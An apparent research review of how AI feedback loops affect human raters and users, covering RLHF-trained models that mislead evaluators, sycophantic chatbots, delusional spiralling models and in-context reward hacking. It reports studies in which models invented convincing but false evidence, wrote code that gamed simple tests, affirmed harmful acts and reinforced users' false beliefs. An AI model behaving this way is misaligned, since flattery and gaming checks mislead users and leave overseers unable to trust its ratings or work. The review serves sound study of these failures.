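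Ratings can change even when no AI output is involved. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change them deliberately. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, then watched pairs of short clips and chose the better clip in each pair. They could reasonably prefer either the clip that collected more points or the clip with the better decisions. These can differ, since buying a lottery ticket may be a mistake even if the ticket wins. An algorithm that learns from such choices has to assume that people follow one rule or the other, so the researchers tried to make participants follow the rule the algorithm assumed.

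Showing the relevant number next to each clip worked for both rules, with about 40 people in each group. Teaching people to calculate it also worked for both, with ten people in each group. When other participants had the same training and then rated clips from a different game, the training worked only for the points rule. The researchers suspect that the harder rule had tired people out. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly towards the points rule, while asking which one reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. These wording results are tentative because each group had only nine people.

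The researchers tried to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what people wanted, and they kept the scoring rules the same throughout. In the notation used earlier, r(x; θ) changed while the rater's goal did not. If a developer's annotators start to rate old answers differently, the cause could be a new instruction sheet rather than months of exposure to a chatbot. Most of the interventions helped the algorithm learn the game's true goal, so this kind of influence is not necessarily harmful, but training people on the points rule made the algorithm do worse.

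### Wrong answers that look right

Ratings can also rise for bad answers while raters' standards stay the same. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They asked 45 people to judge outputs from before and after the training, giving them three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Training barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose, and people accepted far more of the wrong outputs.

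| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | Ratings of arguments for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people ran.

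Wen and colleagues describe the result as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate, but their study compared the outputs of two models and did not show a change in the evaluators themselves. The evaluators did not know which model had produced what they were judging. They wanted correct answers throughout but had more trouble recognising them in the RLHF-trained model's outputs, so they were fooled in the sense described earlier. More time or better tools would help raters who are fooled, but might not help raters whose standards have changed.

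Researchers disagree about how the models came to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model saw none of the story. Training under these conditions can teach a model to give convincing answers but not correct ones. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

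They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their own results don't quite support that. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not return. Some other difference between the set-ups, such as the newer model, must have mattered too. They also repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original human data remain good evidence that people accept wrong answers from a model trained to sound right, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model when the necessary information is available.

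### Whether the change outlasts the AI

Several of these experiments found a change that briefly outlasted the AI output. Glickman and Sharot's participants chose more white men after the generated images had left the screen, and people who had used a slanted writing assistant gave different survey answers afterwards. In the experiment with faces, however, the network's answers still appeared between judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that one habit carried over to a new game, but the researchers had taught that habit themselves.

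None of these effects was measured days or weeks later. Glickman and Sharot say how long the effect lasts is an open question, and Wu notes that a one-off study cannot show drift over repeated rounds of training. In 2023, AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* reported that Jakesch's team was looking into how long the effects last.

Even a temporary change in judgement could matter for someone who uses an AI every day. Suppose each session raises her rating of a certain kind of answer by 2 points, and half of the accumulated rise fades before the next session. She begins her second session 1 point above her original rating, her third 1.5 points above, and later sessions closer and closer to 2 points above. If nine tenths fades each time, she never begins a session more than about 0.2 points above her original rating. The long-run rise in this example is nine times larger with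 the slower fading, but a single-session experiment would miss this difference because it measures only the initial 2 points.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which users' preferences move towards the AI's outputs after every round of retraining, and cites research on biased writing assistants as support. In the model, these shifts do not fade, so a preference stays where the last round left it until new outputs move it again.

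## What flattering assistants do to users' judgement and ratings

A sycophantic chatbot takes each user's side, so unlike a slanted writing assistant, which pushes everyone towards the same view, it could affect people a great deal without changing the average opinion. Warnings about such chatbots tend to combine three claims that each need separate evidence: users prefer flattery, flattery changes their judgement, and repeated flattery lowers the standard by which they later judge AI. Only a falling standard would count as rater drift, but a preference for flattery can widen the proxy gap even if no user ever changes.

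### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models for what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming a person's actions, outlook or self-image. A model can do this without agreeing to any factual claim. The models responded to 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user asked whether it had been wrong to pretend to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand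 the relationship.

On average, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was 0% by design and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On the advice requests, people endorsed the asker's behaviour 39% of the time, which would put the models at about 87%. The models sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases and endorsed the harmful acts in 47%. For the advice requests and harmful acts, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that took a clear stance, which left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests for the median model. Those rates therefore measure how often a model sides with the user when it takes a clear stance, not how often users will encounter flattery overall.

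This lean shows little sign of growing. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance had not risen significantly since 2024. A related trait, relationship-seeking, has increased. It means friend-like behaviour such as humour, self-disclosure and simulated emotion. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on this trait and found that scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Even if the trend across models is flat, a single release can still be much more flattering than others, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

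### Whether flattery changes judgement

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds of chat with a version of GPT-4o.

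| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Neither the tone of the reply nor its label significantly changed these effects. People trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

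All these percentages compare flattery with criticism. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), includes the instructions for the live chats. One version of GPT-4o had to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so everyone in the comparison group met disapproval, whatever they had done. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference arose because flattery made people surer of themselves and how much because criticism made them doubt themselves. For the Reddit posts, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think the critical reply was closer to the truth, but nobody had judged the real conflicts discussed in the live chats. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and report that people often read neutral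 replies as approval.

A later project that shares some of the same researchers did include a neutral chatbot. For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built one by adding a second step that removed validating language from each draft reply. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so this is not a failed replication, but it suggests that criticism produced part of the earlier effect. The pattern was similar in a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than users of a chatbot that challenged them,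 but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with and without AI advice. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing savings or working out a tax bill. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, then made their choice either straight away or after a chat of up to four minutes. Some chatted with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one that the researchers had told to help users feel confident in their leaning. The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, for instance towards sending the stranger a lot of money or very little.

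| Before the final choice | Gap between the two groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| More flattering chatbot | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap, even though 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation for the narrowing is that the remaining considerations included things people had overlooked, which influenced them more than another argument for what they already thought. The size of the effect depends on the measure. When the researchers used people's stated certainty instead of their choices in three either-or tasks, the reduction in the gap fell from about 0.21 to 0.13.

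These results conflict less with Cheng and colleagues' than they seem to. The more flattering chatbot left the two groups 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have reported that sycophancy polarises people. Flattery seems to strengthen people's existing views, while new information tends to moderate them, so a chatbot's overall effect depends on how much of each it provides. The more flattering chatbot also made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did and improved their accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not significant in every analysis. Measuring only polarisation would miss this poorer match between confidence and accuracy.

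The effect of flattery also depends on the task. An adviser who has read the rules of an investment problem can point out a risk the investor has missed. A chatbot that hears only one side of a quarrel has much less to add, and the user has more pride at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may have stronger effects on matters tied to a person's identity. Politics is a likely example. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models in that study had no effect on attitudes, so the strength of the flattery mattered there too.

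Ordinary levels of flattery can still do harm in some tasks. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave people a puzzle in which they had to discover a hidden rule. An unmodified language model hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. To solve the puzzle, people need to see cases that could prove their guess wrong, and an agreeable assistant is likely to leave those out. In the investment task, by contrast, pointing out a single overlooked consideration may be enough to improve the choice.

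Two of the teams also tried to identify which part of a flattering answer has the effect. Rathje and colleagues attribute the rise in extremity to a one-sided selection of facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversation to validation. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best, followed by agreement and then flattering language. If this holds more widely, approval and persuasion mostly come from different parts of an answer, and a developer could make a chatbot's arguments more balanced without losing much approval, provided that it stayed warm.

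### Whether users prefer flattery

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. They also trusted the flattering model more, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, for three turns each. The sycophantic chatbot was the one 54.6% most wanted to continue with, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

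Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer the more flattering chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if users demanded more and more flattery.

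In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model: the default, an "objective" version told to value accuracy over agreement, or one of two sycophantic versions. The default scored 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, while the objective version scored 3.76 and 3.73. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default on any measure. The default was already agreeable, siding with the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time on three tests where 50% would be neutral. Approval seems to rise as a model goes from independent to agreeable, then level off. This could explain why studies that compare flattery with criticism find a strong preference for flattery, while a study that compares an ordinary chatbot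 with a more flattering one finds none. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models close to the level of flattery that users like best.

That would limit the incentive to add more flattery, but it would not keep models accurate. Naveed and Fain also asked each version factual questions and then repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Yet people who had discussed policy with the most sycophantic version rated it about as highly as the default, since their conversations gave them little chance to see it abandon a correct answer. Developers relying on those ratings alone would have had no reason to reject it. An important limitation is that the objective version may have differed in warmth as well as in agreement, so users may have disliked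 how it disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself.

People may also think less of an AI that criticizes them. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 Americans chose how to handle a made-up dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. When an AI agreed with their reasoning, they grew more confident in their choice. When it disagreed, their confidence did not fall significantly, but they saw the AI as more machine-like and were less interested in using it for similar conversations. In such a case, a developer would see lower approval for the critical answer, and the user would not have reconsidered anything.

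It is less clear than some reports suggest whether users notice flattery. According to Stanford, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study called the flattering and critical models objective at the same rate, which suggests that they could not tell when an AI was too agreeable. But this finding comes from written comments, and no participant had used both kinds of model. When Ibrahim and colleagues' participants tried three chatbots in a row, those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that their choice gave the most objective advice.

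Even users who recognise flattery may welcome it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) covers users' discussions of ChatGPT. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy, and about 10% were positive about it or related behaviour. Some users described it as therapeutic. Teaching raters to spot flattery might therefore do little to stop them rewarding it.

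### Whether repeated flattery lowers the standard

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less, and users' standards could take much longer to fall. The longest test of sycophancy itself is Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, which randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

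Users of the sycophantic chatbot differed less than the neutral group in how inclined they were to ask the chatbot for personal advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent no less time with them. Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. The satisfaction result needs replication more than the first because satisfaction was an exploratory measure.

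The trial found no detectable change in intellectual humility or in how favourably people compared themselves with the average person. The shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and persisted. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew over the three weeks, and it also grew in the neutral group, though less steeply. The other measures, including how helpful people found the conversation, stayed flat or fell slightly. If flattery had been steadily lowering users' standards, their ratings of the same chatbot should have risen. Boredom could have offset that rise, but nothing in the trial shows that it did.

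Sycophantic chatbots may have raised the standard people apply to each other. In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that it would take more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them. In the three-week trial, people in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 40% of the drop in social satisfaction. People used to effortless understanding may become less satisfied with their friends without judging chatbots more leniently.

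Kirk and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring drift in ratings, because people rated the same system after every session for four weeks. It assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a model, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Warmth isn't the same as flattery, though both can win approval without making an answer more useful. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people liked the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Neither kind had a significant lead in helpfulness throughout the month. First-session ratings would therefore have overstated how engaging people later found the warm versions.

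At the same time, people who used the warm versions became more interested in AI companionship, ending the month about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who used the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. A developer's choice of proxy therefore matters. A developer tracking ratings of engagingness would have seen the appeal of warmth fade, whereas one counting returning users might have considered warmth a success.

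A single conversation with an AI can make people more likely to say they would choose one again. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations also shifted preferences towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Participants may simply have learned that the AI was better than they had thought, rather than lowered their standards, since they rated its emotional support about one point higher after trying it than they had expected.

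The same experiments suggest another way ratings could rise. People who had asked for an AI at the start rated its support above a human's, while those who had asked for a human mostly did not, even though an automated check found the AI's replies equally empathetic in both groups. If using AI makes more people willing to use it, and they then rate it as highly as those who chose it at the start, average ratings will rise without any improvement in the replies. Shi and colleagues did not track how these newly willing users rated later conversations.

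None of these teams asked people to rate the same flattering and plain answers before and after weeks of use, so the claim that flattery lowers people's standards for AI has not been tested directly. The limited indirect evidence points slightly against it. There is much stronger evidence that people prefer agreement to criticism and that heavy flattery makes them more sure of themselves.

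## How a conversation can reinforce a false belief without the chatbot aiming at it

Experiments on flattery mostly measure people's views before and after a conversation, so they show little about how a belief builds from one reply to the next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of that process. In the paper, delusional spiralling means growing more confident in a false belief over a long exchange with a chatbot. The simulated user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

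### One round of the conversation

The user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations, "safe" is the truth. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds.
2. The bot draws two facts about the question, such as headlines from that day's news. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
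3. With probability π, the bot gives the reply that best supports the opinion she has just stated, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

A sycophantic chatbot has no preferred belief for the user and doesn't plan beyond the current reply. If she calls vaccines dangerous in one round and safe in the next, it supports each opinion. Any spiral comes from the interaction, because a supportive reply makes her more likely to repeat the same opinion, which brings more support.

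This loop occurs within the conversation, without retraining or ratings. The bot's rule and the value of π stay fixed, but the user's stated opinion influences the next reply, much as a rating influences the next version of a model. *Teacher Knows It Best* describes a variant by Gallacher in which the bot's sycophancy also responds to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral. In Chandra and colleagues' version, the spiral can occur without this added response.

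A naive user treats every reply as an impartial report. A fact that points to danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so each reply reporting such a fact multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. A reply pointing the other way divides them by 1.5. How far her odds move therefore depends on the net number of confirmations, which is the number of replies for the false view minus the number against it.

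| Net confirmations of the false view | Odds on the false view | Belief in the false view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 9 | 38 to 1 | 97% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

If the bot always flatters, the last column also gives the chance that its next reply will push her further towards the falsehood. At 50%, the next reply is equally likely to push her either way, but after three net confirmations it is more than three times as likely to push her towards the false belief as away from it. Twelve net confirmations take her past 99%, the level that Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. That level represents the confidence at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

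### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Even at π = 0.1, naive users spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial bot. At π = 1, half of these users became almost certain of the falsehood. At that setting, the replies contain no information about vaccines, so each user ends up convinced of whichever answer she happened to favour early on.

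Some of this harm could come from false claims alone, regardless of what the user had said. To separate this effect from that of feedback, the researchers simulated another bot that invents replies at random with probability π. This bot also misinforms people, but its inventions do not depend on the user's opinion, so there is no feedback loop. Naive users spiralled less often with this bot at every positive value of π.

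The paper presents most of its rates as charts, but they can be calculated from the likelihoods of 3/5 and 2/5. The table gives the approximate share of naive users who reach 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. The last column is for a bot that flatters using only true facts, a remedy discussed later.

| π | Invents support for the user's view | Invents replies at random | Selects true facts that support the user's view |
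|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 5% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 23% | 15% |

At π = 0.5, random invention raises the rate from 0.7% to 5%, and tying the inventions to the user's opinion raises it to 31%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the feedback.

It is hard to say which row resembles a real chatbot. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70% as a rough value of π for leading models, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that models in those tests switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed. Testing whether a model changes its answer under pressure also does not measure how often it selects evidence to please someone.

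### Flattering with true facts

Stopping the bot from inventing things doesn't prevent it from reinforcing a false belief, because a truthful sycophant still chooses which of the two facts it has drawn to report. When the user voices the false view, the bot can support her unless both facts point to the truth, so it does so with probability 1 − (3/5)² = 64%. An impartial bot would give her a misleading fact 40% of the time.

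For an undecided user, this selection makes no difference on average. Half the time she voices the falsehood, and the bot's reply misleads her 64% of the time. The other half she voices the true view, and the reply misleads her only when both facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. The average is 40%, the same as for an impartial bot. But as she leans towards the falsehood, she voices it more often. Once her belief in it passes about 71%, more than half of an always-sycophantic bot's replies mislead her, so they tend to strengthen that belief. Below that level they tend to weaken it. If misleading replies outnumber the others by three near the start, that is enough to take her past 71%.

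The remedy cuts the rate of spirals at π = 1 from 50% to about 15%. Some spirals remain because the user treats the facts as a fair sample, even though the bot has selected them to suit her. In the simulations, truthful flattery still produced significantly more spirals than impartial replies at π = 0.1.

People make the same mistake with selected examples. In the hidden-rule puzzle described earlier, from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 people started from the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "numbers going up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

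| Further examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by an ordinary chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot misled people without telling them anything false. People in the random group were the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group), so the exact difference in confidence is uncertain. The puzzle also lasted only three rounds and had little bearing on participants' lives.

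The paper's mathematical argument covers any number of competing hypotheses. In it, the chatbot draws examples that would be typical if the user's guess were right. Averaged over many users, these examples leave each hypothesis exactly as popular as before, but each user becomes more certain of her initial guess.

### Users who expect flattery

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows how the bot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates it from how closely the replies follow her statements.

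Informed users spiralled far less often. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the charts of their rates use a scale that runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. When the bot could invent facts, informed users' rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher values the rate fell, because constant agreement lets the user recognize that the bot is flattering her. She then ignores it and her belief stays near 50%, so she avoids the falsehood but learns nothing about vaccines. A bot that flatters only sometimes is harder to discount, because many of its replies are worth believing.

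Combining the two remedies, a truthful bot and informed users, did not remove the risk either. These users spiralled significantly more often than the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards, and more often than informed users whose bot invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when the bot selects true facts than when it invents them, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. An always-sycophantic bot that invents facts agrees with every statement, whereas a truthful one contradicts the user in 36% of the rounds in which she voices the false view.

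Bayes' rule guarantees that these remaining effects are small. If a user's model of the bot is right, her odds on the falsehood start at 1 and still average 1 across all the conversations she might have. If more than one conversation in 99 reached odds of 99 to 1, the average would exceed 1. So she can spiral at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of flattery she considered possible. The "ideal Bayesians" of the paper's title therefore include both users who wrongly trust the bot, for whom the effect is large, and users who understand it, for whom it is small.

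Real people who suspect flattery may not reason like the informed user. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who became convinced he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but still grew more convinced of their false beliefs. The informed user goes wrong only because she cannot tell which replies to discount, while some real users recognise flattery and welcome it.

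### What changes outside a closed conversation

The simulated user starts at 50% confidence in the false belief, which suits an open question better than an outlandish one. Someone who gives an idea a 1% chance would need 23 net confirmations to reach 99%, and at first she would voice it in only one round out of a hundred. In the other 99, she would voice the true view and a sycophantic bot would support it. The model is therefore a more convincing explanation of how an existing doubt can harden than of how a bizarre belief begins.

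She also learns about vaccines only from the bot. Suppose instead that she reads some impartial facts elsewhere and trusts them equally. Counting each factor of 1.5 as one step, an outside fact moves her an average of 0.2 steps towards the truth (3/5 minus 2/5). If she is convinced of the falsehood, each reply from an always-sycophantic but truthful bot moves her an average of 0.28 steps the other way. Two outside facts per reply would be enough to move her back towards the truth. If the bot invents support, each reply moves her a full step, and she would need more than five outside facts per reply.

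Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Their user has some tendency to return to her usual view, but feedback from the assistant works against it. The strength of this feedback is how strongly the assistant echoes her multiplied by how much she likes flattery. Below a threshold, her scepticism outweighs the feedback. Above it, her belief can settle on either side, and only strong, authentic evidence will dislodge it. In the symmetrical version of the model, where the threshold is 1, raising the feedback from 1.5 to 2 nearly triples the strength of evidence needed. Unlike evidence from a newspaper or a sceptical friend, this evidence reaches her through the assistant, and it strengthens the feedback if the assistant picks sources to match her view.

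Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That bound holds only for people in the same closed conversation who start with the same doubts. A less logical person with better sources could easily do better. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* adds that the model is far from real conditions because it reduces a belief to two options. A real chatbot can suggest ideas the user had never considered, which may make it more dangerous than the simulated one. It can also repeat itself, and a careful listener would not count a repeated point as new evidence.

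### What documented cases can confirm

Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. They also cite press reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported such harm and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. They kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so it is unclear from this figure whether the chatbots flattered these people more than other users.

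Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied what appear to be largely the same logs in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. They tested whether a message endorsing a delusion, from either the user or the chatbot, made later ones from either side more likely. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbots only echoed their users.

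| Earlier messages from | Later messages from | Typical increase in the odds of endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.0 times |
| User | User | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot | User | 1.5 times |
| User | Chatbot | 1.3 times |

Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbots, but it faded within a turn or two, so their average effect was low. The strongest link was a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages, which Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out because its bot responds only to the user's latest opinion. A real chatbot may keep a delusion going even when the user starts to doubt it, so reducing sycophancy might not be enough to stop a spiral.

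The order of messages is weaker evidence than an experiment, which Mehta and colleagues say would be unethical. For example, a long role-play could fill both sides of a conversation with strange claims without either side persuading the other. The logs also record only what the chatbots wrote, so researchers cannot tell from them whether a chatbot represented the user's belief as a goal. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Moore attributes the spirals to badly calibrated social behaviour more than to an "evil AI".

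Medical case reports can sometimes show whether the belief or the chatbot came first. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through GPT-4o. Her doctors read the logs, and the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre says that she had no such idea before a night of intense chatbot use. The chatbot first told her that it could not replace her brother, then increasingly affirmed that he had left a digital trace. But she was also grieving and had recently worked a 36-hour shift.

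*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages for him before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. Other cases have an obvious competing cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient with a drug-related manic episode, during which the chatbot corroborated the patient's delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with a fever after a week without sleep.

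Such reports confirm that chatbots have supported delusions, and at least one delusion seems to have first appeared during a conversation. The reports cannot show whether the person would have become ill anyway. Israel National News' *Study warns chatbot may cause hallucinations* describes psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin's review of 20 media reports. Morrin considers it unclear whether chatbots alone can trigger psychosis in people with no underlying vulnerability. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases at one large medical centre involved a first episode of psychosis. This could be because chatbots helped bring on the illness or because people in the early stages of psychosis spent more time talking to them.

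## Reward hacking within a single session of repeated feedback

When a language model repeatedly revises its work in response to an evaluator's scores and comments, the scores may rise while the work stays the same or gets worse. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking when it happens within one session, with no change to the model's weights.

### Optimising without changing the weights

A language model bases each output on its context, which is all the text it has been given. In a revision session, the context includes earlier drafts, their scores and the evaluator's comments. If a comment praises a dramatic opening, the next draft will probably have a more dramatic one, although in a new conversation the model would write as it did before. Feedback in the context therefore has some of the same effect as weight updates in training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight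 of the Task*, treats changes to weights, selection among outputs and revisions to text as three routes to the same failure, in which optimisation exploits an evaluator's mistakes.

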